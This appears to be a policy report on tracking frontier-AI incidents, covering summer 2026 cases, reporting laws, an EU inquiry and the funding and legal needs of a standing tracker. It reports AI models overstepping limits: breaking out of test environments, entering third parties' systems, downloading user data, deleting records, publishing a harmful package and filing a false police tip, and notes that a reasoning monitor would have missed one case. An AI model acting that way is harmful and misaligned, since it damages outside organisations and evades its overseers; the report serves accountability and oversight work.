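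Developers see many incidents that never reach X. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, analyses several cases from the summer of 2026 in which models broke through their limits and acted against real systems. The cases were reported by OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, by Anthropic and by the UK's AI Security Institute. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Many of those episodes probably happened in training or tests, where there was no customer to post a screenshot. The companies may be using a much looser definition than the Observatory does, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

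## Incidents that only developers can see, and whom the law requires them to tell

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had told the model to come up with example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

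Philadelphia police learned of the false homicide tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The delay was 81 days by the published dates. Searching X would not have revealed this incident, because no outside user saw it happen and the website's operators had no reason to connect another piece of spam with AI.

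Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw, or worked around limits on its access. Some involved American federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police identified the Philadelphia website in a statement to the press.

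### Who noticed first

In more serious cases, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The table combines dates from CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (July 2026)* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Anthropic's September follow-up. CERT-EU is the cybersecurity service for EU institutions.

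| Incident | Who noticed first | When the affected party knew | When the public knew | Earlier public trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face was first to disclose it | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | Hugging Face's own notice |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model enter two organisations' systems | Anthropic, on 24 July | 27 July at the earliest | 30 July | None known |
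| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a harmful software package and enters a security company's systems | The package registry's software removed the package; Anthropic traced it to Claude on 24 July | 27 July at the earliest | 30 July | The package, online for about an hour |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters third parties' systems in January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September | 9 September | None known |
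| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false tip on 18 July | Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October | None known; the tip was in the website's records as spam |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it five days later. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach that month had not noticed anything. If Hugging Face had also missed its breach, Anthropic might have started looking much later, although OpenAI could still have discovered the problem by itself.

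The package is the only case in the table where a trace of Claude's activity was public before anyone disclosed the incident. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. A very alert security researcher might have saved a copy, but would have had little chance of finding out that an AI model had written it during a test. Trackers can use such a trace mainly to confirm the developer's account after the incident is disclosed.

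Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. The search left out some runs that also had internet access, and one of those contained the January incident. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a second look, and found no further cases as serious. This wider search, which nobody outside the company could have done, is good evidence that Anthropic has few other incidents of this kind from that period.

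Anthropic's account of the three incidents changed as well. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they kept writing that their targets were simulated. By September, after more experiments, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

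The reported facts changed too. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had taken login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The September summary adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A tracker that copied the July version and never updated its entry would now understate the harm.

Better monitoring should shorten some of these delays, but it can also miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

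Outside testers sometimes see incidents that only the developer would otherwise see. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. Private testers may be less able to publish, and they can also miss incidents. Irregular, the company that built the tests involved in Anthropic's other incidents, did not know that the tests had internet access, and neither did Anthropic.

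### What the reporting laws cover

The main laws on frontier-model incidents require companies to tell officials, not the public. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues criticise both for covering only a handful of developers and the most extreme events, and for not requiring public disclosure. They also point out that companies report to different authorities under the EU's AI Act, none of which has to combine or publish the reports.

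The New York threshold and deadline below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's deadlines come from its code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
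| What counts | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer by a model | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
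| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An annual anonymised summary from 2027; individual reports are exempt from public records requests | Annual reports from the new office, but no duty to publish each incident | No duty to publish reports |

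Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could matter more to a watchdog than another reporting deadline, because an auditor with access to a company's records might find incidents that the company missed or didn't judge serious enough to report.

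California's definition excludes most of the incidents in the first table. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and no injury appears in the published accounts. Catastrophic harm means, roughly, more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's case comes closest because its models broke out of a test environment, but it is less clear whether they deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four incidents, so they are unlikely to meet this part of the definition.

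The Office of Emergency Services must start producing its annual summaries on 1 January 2027. If the first one reports no incidents, that would not mean that nothing went wrong in 2026, because companies may have disclosed every incident in the table voluntarily, without any of the incidents meeting the legal test.

The European code fits the break-ins better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to make an initial report. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July. If the code applied, a report would have been due by 29 July, a day before the public found out. The false tip in Philadelphia probably wouldn't have to be reported under any jurisdiction's rules. It was a minor incident, but 100,000 such tips could overwhelm a police force, and officials would get no early warning if each tip were exempt from reporting.

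### The European Commission's inquiry and the research exemption

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The rules had applied for a year by then. On 31 July, officials said they were already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

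Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't escape.

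The answer to a formal request is more useful than a voluntary document because lying in it is risky. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers can by itself lead to a fine. The answers go to the Commission, though, and a watchdog may never see them.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

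The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment. Several lawyers doubt that it does, because both companies' incidents happened during tests.

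Bloomberg's sources gave another reading, in which the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that view, the test itself might be exempt, but a company that intends to sell a model must still work out what could go wrong with it, including while staff are testing it. This reading is plausible for models that later reach customers, but harder to apply to Anthropic's internal research model, which the company does not plan to release.

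The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers seem to have had planned trials in mind, such as trying out a medical system in a hospital, and the two companies had meant to keep their models in simulations. The Commission could reply that a test takes place in real-world conditions if the model enters a real company's database, whatever the tester intended, but no court has settled the question.

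The exemption would be weakest for a case like the one in Philadelphia. Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, so its use the following July was hardly pre-market testing, but that incident did the least damage. The law may therefore apply more easily to a trivial incident with an old model than to a serious one with a new model, though it would not require anyone to report the trivial one.

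If the exemption covers incidents in testing, companies won't have to report them even to the AI Office, and trackers and the rest of the public will depend on what developers choose to publish. If the Commission's reported view prevails, a decision against either company could give trackers a detailed official account to cite.

### Sources left for a watchdog

Voluntary reports currently contain the most detail. OpenAI's September disclosures are one example, and Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing its findings, with clear criteria for what it will report and when. Without such criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a drop in reports means fewer incidents or a higher threshold for reporting.

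Other developers that have reported no incidents may have had none or may never have looked, so their silence is as ambiguous as a missing bias audit in New York City. A tracker could record whether each developer says it has searched its test records, and which dates and how many runs the search covered. Anthropic's entry would list 481 million records. The entry for a developer that has published no search would be visibly blank, so readers would not mistake its silence for a clean record.

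Employees can reveal incidents their company has decided not to publish, but the law mostly encourages them to go to officials. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect disclosures to charities or journalists. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year, so a watchdog may learn that someone reported a concern but not which company it was about.

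EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect someone who goes public, for instance if they first reported the problem to the authorities and nobody acted in time. An engineer in Dublin may therefore, in some cases, have much more protection when speaking to a tracker than a colleague in San Francisco. A leaked account from either engineer would need the same corroboration as a worker's anonymous report about monitoring software.

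Anthropic's agreement with METR provides a less risky way to share some of this information. METR has wide access to the company's records, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Such an arrangement depends on the company's consent, so it can't replace whistleblowing at a company that wants to hide something.

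Affected organisations can be the most useful sources, since they don't share the developer's interest in how an incident is presented. Hugging Face disclosed before OpenAI did, and the Philadelphia police supplied a name that Anthropic had withheld. Legal disputes may reveal further details. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit involving Hugging Face in the site's tracker of OpenAI's agents.

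Government bodies are a special case because public records laws apply to them. Anthropic said it had notified every American agency involved in the cases it reported in October, so those agencies should hold the notices. A watchdog would have to guess which federal, state and local bodies to ask, but it could request any message from an AI developer about unintended actions on the agency's website. Some agencies would refuse on security grounds, but even a redacted notice could show when the incident happened and when the agency heard about it.

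California also lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. A watchdog with good evidence could therefore alert officials to an incident even if the developer had decided it didn't need reporting. The report form has to record whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, which outsiders will seldom know.

### Confidentiality and its limits

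Developers and officials have two good reasons to keep some reports private. The first is security, because a full account of how a model entered a system could help someone else do the same, especially if the organisation hasn't fixed the weakness. Anthropic published its July report while it was still trying to contact one of the three organisations, so it was sensible to withhold that organisation's name.

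The second is candour, since staff are more likely to write down exactly what went wrong if they don't expect a journalist or an opposing lawyer to read it. Companies may also search less thoroughly for incidents if every discovery leads to bad publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and now face possible investigations, and a competitor could conclude that it is safer not to look.

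Aviation shows that people can be candid about safety problems even when their reports are published. Pilots and other staff can report in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details and puts the reports in a public database. Removing those details hides who made a report because there are so many pilots and flights. Anonymity would be harder for AI developers because only a few companies build frontier models. Readers would have had little trouble identifying OpenAI from an anonymous report about a model that broke into Hugging Face.

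Delaying the release of technical details would protect security better than anonymity in such cases. An organisation usually needs only weeks to repair its systems, so officials could withhold those details until then and publish the basic facts sooner. Anthropic showed that a fairly full account is possible when it released a lightly redacted record of the Mythos 5 incident while keeping the other organisations' details private.

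The argument from candour is stronger for interviews and internal analysis than for dates. Publishing when an incident happened, when the developer found it and when the affected party heard about it would rarely help an attacker or embarrass an individual engineer. In Philadelphia, the dates when the incident happened and when the affected party heard about it were enough to reveal the 81-day gap. The date Anthropic found the false tip would show how much of that gap came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting.

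## What a standing frontier tracker needs in access, money and legal protection

No existing tracker could have reconstructed the Philadelphia case from its own sources, because Anthropic and the police each held part of the evidence. A standing tracker (a permanent team that records which frontier models are in use and what goes wrong with them) would regularly need information from organisations with no duty to share it.

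| Requirement | What exists now | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | Access to X on the company's terms | Several platforms, on terms that last for years | Platforms, or lawmakers who oblige them |
| Model interfaces | Ordinary customer accounts | A promise not to suspend accounts over good-faith tests | Developers |
| Confidential reports | Web forms and official whistleblower channels | Legal protection for people who report to a charity | Legislatures |
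| Official summaries | California's anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Dates, developers and types of harm for each incident | State and EU officials |
| Handling of dangerous detail | Each editor's judgement | A written rule on what to withhold and for how long | The tracker, with outside security experts |
| Right of reply | Some indexes let developers comment before publication | A fixed deadline, with replies printed beside the entry | The tracker |
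| Correction log | Stable incident numbers | A dated public list of changes and the reasons for them | The tracker |

A tracker could write its own rules for handling dangerous details, replies and corrections within weeks. Everything else it needs requires other people's agreement or a change in the law.

### Access on companies' terms

All of the Loss of Control Observatory's published data come from X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, whose chatbot Grok appears in those data. Nothing suggests that X has interfered, but it could raise the price of access or end it. X, then called Twitter, ended free access in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

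The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let qualifying researchers, including some at non-profits, study public posts. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to provide this access. But the research has to concern systemic risks in the EU that arise from the platforms, such as the spread of illegal content. A study that uses complaints on X to learn about coding agents might not qualify.

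Verification also conflicts with privacy. Shaffer Shane and colleagues remove usernames before anyone reviews the posts, and they use only language models that don't keep the posts for training. They also suggest contacting users when a case needs firmer evidence, which requires knowing who posted. A standing tracker could keep identities in a separate, encrypted file that only two editors can open, and delete each identity after checking the case.

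Checking a model for changes every hour can cost a few dollars a year, but the developer can close the tracker's account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he tested whether its image generator would reproduce film stills. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make a legal promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow agreed disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. Somebody independent would help decide which researchers qualify for the technical promise.

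These protections remain mostly voluntary. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to support an exemption for research on AI bias from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the researchers' main problem was companies' control over accounts. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe-harbour promise for companies to adopt. A tracker needs little protection if it only sends short prompts to see whether a model has changed. It needs much more if it tests whether the model's safeguards still work, because developers' terms usually forbid attempts to get round them.

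### Confidential reports and the aviation model

The AI Incident Database's founder had hoped that companies and governments would run their own databases and share the contents. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that, eight years on, this has not happened as hoped. McGregor blames liability, since anyone suing a company over harm can demand its internal documents. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the result.

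McGregor recommends that companies' lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might make products safer, but it would leave outsiders with no record of the incidents. Careful companies still have a reason to want public statistics. McGregor told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*) that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

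Aviation solved a similar problem by offering people some protection from penalties in return for reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, pays for it. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can send NASA a report within ten days and get back a stamped slip as proof of filing. If the FAA later learns of the error from another source, the slip can spare the pilot a fine or a suspended licence, provided the mistake was unintentional and the pilot has a clean recent record. Regulations also bar the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

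Pilots report to the system because the regulator promises leniency and because they trust NASA, which can't punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses the same choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as host. A charity could take NASA's role because it can't punish anyone either, but only a regulator could offer developers a lower fine for reporting promptly to an independent body.

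That offer would do little for individual staff. Pilots fear losing a licence, which the FAA controls, but an AI engineer is more likely to fear losing a job or being sued for breach of confidence, and a regulator's leniency prevents neither. A confidential channel would therefore need a law that protects disclosures to approved charities and a rule that keeps the reports from litigants. Such a rule has a precedent in American health care, where federal law since 2005 has let hospitals share analyses of medical errors with approved private organisations and has largely kept those analyses out of court.

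### Official declarations and the Landmine Monitor

The Landmine Monitor is closer to what a frontier tracker would be, because non-governmental groups run it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines set it up in 1998 to follow compliance with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty requires each member state to send the United Nations an annual declaration of its stockpiles, mined areas and progress in destroying mines. The declarations are public, and the Monitor's researchers, many of whom work in the countries they cover, compare them with field reports, casualty records and news. The Monitor publishes the results country by country.

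The Monitor has no right to inspect anything, so its access comes from states' annual declarations, its local researchers and its standing at treaty meetings, where governments hear its findings in front of one another. That access depends on states staying in the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn since 2025, so the Monitor can no longer count on declarations from them.

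A frontier tracker could copy the method of comparing declarations with outside evidence. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and a short report whenever they release a new frontier model. The tracker could compare these documents with its own evidence every year and print each developer's response. But the release reports don't cover models that stay inside the company. Developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the state doesn't have to publish those summaries.

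Landmines are easier to track than AI in two other ways. Mines leave craters and casualties that a local researcher can document, while a model running on a company's own servers leaves nothing comparable for outsiders to see. The rule on mines is simple, since any use of an antipersonnel mine by a member state is a violation. Nobody has agreed on an equally simple rule for AI agents, so a tracker would spend much of its time arguing about what counts as a violation.

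Officials could supply better material without a treaty. Shaffer Shane proposed in *AI incident reporting* that the British government add incidents to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), so that departments would report failures of their own AI systems. The ATRS would then be the first official British source to link an inventory to an incident record. In the US, a bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the competing terms for AI incidents and set out a path to federal reporting. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents because they already have procedures for sharing such data and companies resist less. That would cover the break-ins of summer 2026 but probably leave out wrongful arrests and chatbots that encourage self-harm.

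Some AI developers' employees support more sharing, at least as individuals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a priority. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though it does not bind those companies.

### Dangerous detail, replies and corrections

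A tracker could delay technical details without delaying the basic facts by splitting each record in two. The public part would give the date, the developer, the type of harm and when the affected party found out. The restricted part would hold the technical method until a set release date, such as 90 days later or once the organisation has repaired the flaw.

Accepting state secrets would be riskier. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks, combined government officials with outside experts. Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler argue in a draft essay, listed in Shostack's *Lesson-learning workstream*, that classified input needlessly weakened the board's credibility. A watchdog's credibility would suffer more, because it has no official authority to fall back on when readers ask for evidence it can't show.

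A tracker could give a developer five working days to reply before publishing an ordinary record, or 24 hours in an emergency, and then print the reply unedited up to a fixed length. Without a deadline, a developer could delay publication by not answering. The correction log would list each change with its date and cause. For example, Anthropic's revised account of its Opus 4.7 incident would appear as a July entry and a September correction, so that anyone who had cited the July version could see what had changed.

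### What the present trackers live on

The AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 but relied on free hosting until that December, when traffic outgrew it. In November, users transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026).

The AI Incident Database has had several funders but has no obvious permanent one. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $100,000 for maintaining it. Cause IQ, which compiles data on American non-profits, lists a $550,000 grant from the Waking Up Foundation in August 2023. The database's steward, the Responsible AI Collaborative, has also received support from the Mozilla Foundation. Readers can't easily work out the annual budget because, according to Granted AI, the Collaborative's filing shows assets of $1 and reports all expenses through another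 charity. This is legitimate and common, but an organisation that asks others to be transparent should publish a one-page budget.

In March 2022, after its funding grew fivefold, the Collaborative advertised for founding staff in *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (AI Incident Database, 2022). Four years later, the credits in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) name one member of the editing team, Daniel Atherton, followed by groups of trainees from the non-profit Arcadia Impact and the wider community. The database may have other paid staff, but if Atherton left, it would lose the editor who writes its roundups and helped write its rules.

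The Loss of Control Observatory began with money from the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which awards between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants* page. The size of the Observatory's award isn't public. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on milestones, so a charity with a one-year grant of £200,000 would spend nearly £17,000 of its own money before the first payment arrived. The Observatory's study has three authors and credits another colleague with managing the project.

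Deployment inventories seldom have a visible budget. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supports the Atlas of Surveillance as a small part of its work, and volunteers have donated much of the labour. Just over 2,000 research tasks at 20 to 30 minutes each come to between 670 and 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's time, not counting time to check the results. If the Public Law Project spent two hours rechecking each of its 55 tools every quarter, keeping its inventory current would take 440 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of a full-time post.

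Incidents take more labour. The Observatory found 306 in July 2026. If an analyst spent two hours on each, contacting the user and inviting the developer to reply, that month's incidents would take 612 hours, more than four full-time analysts could work in a month. Checking every severe case and a random sample of the others might take two analysts.

A modest standing tracker might need six staff, including an engineer and a part-time lawyer. At £70,000 each, including employment costs, they would cost £420,000 a year. Data, computing, insurance and legal advice could easily bring the total to £600,000. On these rough guesses, the largest Challenge Fund grant would cover only a third of one year's budget.

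### When the grant ends

Funders often prefer new projects. The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not otherwise happen, but a tracker in its second year mostly repeats the work of its first. McGregor doubts that philanthropic money suits maintenance at all. The Observatory has so far avoided this problem. Its study ended in March 2026, but it was still publishing figures in August with the institute's support.

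The Stanford Internet Observatory studied online abuse and disinformation. By 2024 its founding grants were running out, and it faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation. It lost staff and stopped its work on elections, although some research on child safety continued. Its old reports remained useful, but the team could not report on that year's American election as it happened.

Official bodies can end even more abruptly. In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board while the board was investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

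A tracker can prepare for this by holding a year's salaries in reserve and by letting other organisations keep full copies of its public data, so that the database can survive as a frozen copy. It should also agree in advance who will take over or destroy its confidential files, because a file of whistleblowers' names should not survive in that way.

### The conflict that comes with each funder

Government money creates a conflict of interest whenever the government is involved in an incident the tracker covers. The AI Security Institute, for example, funds the Observatory and also ran the Mythos 5 test that affected real people and organisations. To its credit, the institute published the incident itself. But a tracker that depended on its funding would still have to rate the incident's severity, and readers would have to trust that the prospect of another grant had not affected the rating.

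Developers' money is harder to accept, because developers appear in nearly every record. The AI Incident Database is instead seeking money from companies that sell governance and compliance services. Its one-year trial, led by the software company Trustible, offers sponsors early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". These companies have less reason than developers to hide incidents, but they sell more when AI looks dangerous, and some of their customers may be named in the records. Sponsors could reasonably ask for a better download format, but they should have no say in what counts as an incident, and early access should not let them see an accusation before the accused company does.

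The database also has long-standing links to the safety-testing organisation UL. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* announced a research partnership. Paeth and four colleagues wrote the 2024 editors' paper, and its first page states that three of the five worked for UL. Kristian Hammond, a board member, founded a research centre that UL funds, according to the AI Incident Database. UL's commercial arm sells testing and certification, so it has a similar interest to the compliance firms.

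Foundations seem the most neutral funders, but their donors have investments too. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of the money for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was an early investor in Anthropic. The foundation supported part of the work on a separate MIT tracker that classifies the AI Incident Database's records. If it left the field, it could weaken both projects at once.

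One forum essay, *AI incident monitoring*, recommends a broad set of international funders to reduce bias. A simple way to do this would be to cap funding from any one source at 20 per cent of the budget. With a budget of £600,000, no funder could give more than £120,000, and the tracker would need at least five funders. It would also spend more time writing applications, which matters for a staff of six. The tracker should publish every contract and have an outside editor handle any record that concerns a funder.

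### Libel, scraping and subpoenas

A company can sue over a false record that damages it. In England, adding "allegedly" may not protect the tracker, because English law generally treats someone who repeats a libel as if they had made the claim themselves. A business must show serious financial loss, and a publisher can defend itself by proving that the claim is true or that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Evidence that the tracker asked for a reply and corrected mistakes promptly would help with the public-interest defence. American law usually gives publishers more protection, particularly against public figures, who must prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

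Collecting posts is a separate legal risk. X's terms forbid scraping without permission and set damages of $15,000 for every million posts viewed in a day beyond the first million. The Observatory collected about 22,000 posts a day through X's official interface, so it should be safe on both points. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly over how it gathered data for critical reports. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A charity sued in this way has to pay lawyers while the case continues, even if it eventually wins.

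A watchdog can also be drawn into somebody else's lawsuit. In 2025 OpenAI, which was in litigation with Elon Musk, subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, and it asked for documents about their funding and communications. One of the non-profits was the Midas Project, a small American watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, denied receiving any funding from Musk and said that insurers declined to cover the organisation after the subpoena.

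For a tracker with confidential sources, a subpoena for communications would be more dangerous than a libel claim. Many American states protect journalists' sources, but no general federal law does, and a court might not regard a database editor as a journalist. English law protects the sources of anyone responsible for a publication, unless disclosure is necessary for reasons such as justice or national security. London may therefore be safer than San Francisco for a tracker's sources, although the tracker would be more exposed to libel claims there. Wherever it is based, a tracker can't hand over a name it has already deleted under a routine policy, but it must stop deleting once it expects a legal demand.

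### Performance tests

Funders and readers should be able to check for themselves whether a tracker works. The targets below would suit its first two years.

| Test | Target | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from event to record | Half of serious incidents within 14 days of the first public trace | Recent incidents look fast because the slow ones haven't arrived |
| Agreement between coders | Kappa of at least 0.7 for severity and for whether a case qualifies | Two coders can both believe a forged screenshot |
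| Overlap with independent sources | Published every six months, with the origin of each record | Trackers copy from one another |
| Comparison with official totals | A count under the legal definition, published before the official one | Companies may not have reported everything |

The tracker should measure how long it takes to add an incident, both from the date of the event and from the date the first evidence became public. The AI Incident Database added Robert Dillon's arrest nearly two years after it happened, but only the second measurement would show how much of that delay was due to the editors. The tracker should also group incidents by the month in which they happened. Suppose it had recorded 40 of January's incidents by the end of February, 60 by July and 80 by the following January. The February figure would then be half of the eventual total, and readers could use that pattern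 to estimate how incomplete the newest month is.

Speed can conflict with accuracy. The Observatory wants governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily after a severe incident, according to The News International. An official who used such powers because of a forged screenshot could needlessly cut off millions of users. A tracker could issue an alert within hours and label it unverified, then measure the share of alerts it later withdraws.

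Agreement between reviewers varies greatly with the question. The Observatory's two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.70 when scoring evidence of scheming. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same ten incidents and reached only 0.31 on the severity of harm, and 0.56 on which risk level of the EU's AI Act applied. Several language models matched or exceeded the reviewers on severity, but the reviewers agreed so little that matching them doesn't show a model can rate severity reliably.

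Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' errors and propose clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on every question. But the researchers tested the instructions on the same ten incidents used to develop them, so the improvement may not carry over to new cases. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. A standing tracker could have two people independently code 200 records a year and publish how closely they agreed on each field, so that users know which labels they can safely count.

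The overlap test works only if the sources are independent. The OECD's monitor covers the Observatory's March study in one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), and its July total in another. Both entries repeat the Observatory's findings, so neither independently confirms them. McGregor's plan for many specialised databases that share data would make this problem worse unless every record included a note of who found it first. The forum essay's preferred option is a single international authority, which would avoid duplicates but leave no second list for comparison. Several databases that clearly record where their entries came from would be more useful for measuring what each one misses.

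Official totals will soon allow a stricter test of a tracker's coverage. Before California publishes its first summary in 2027, a tracker could publish its own list of incidents that seem to meet the state's definition. If it listed six and the state reported nine, the tracker would have missed at least three. If the state reported four, then for at least two of the six, either the tracker had misread the law or a company had failed to report the incident. The summary will be anonymised, so the tracker might not be able to tell which, but it could send the state its evidence on all six and ask.
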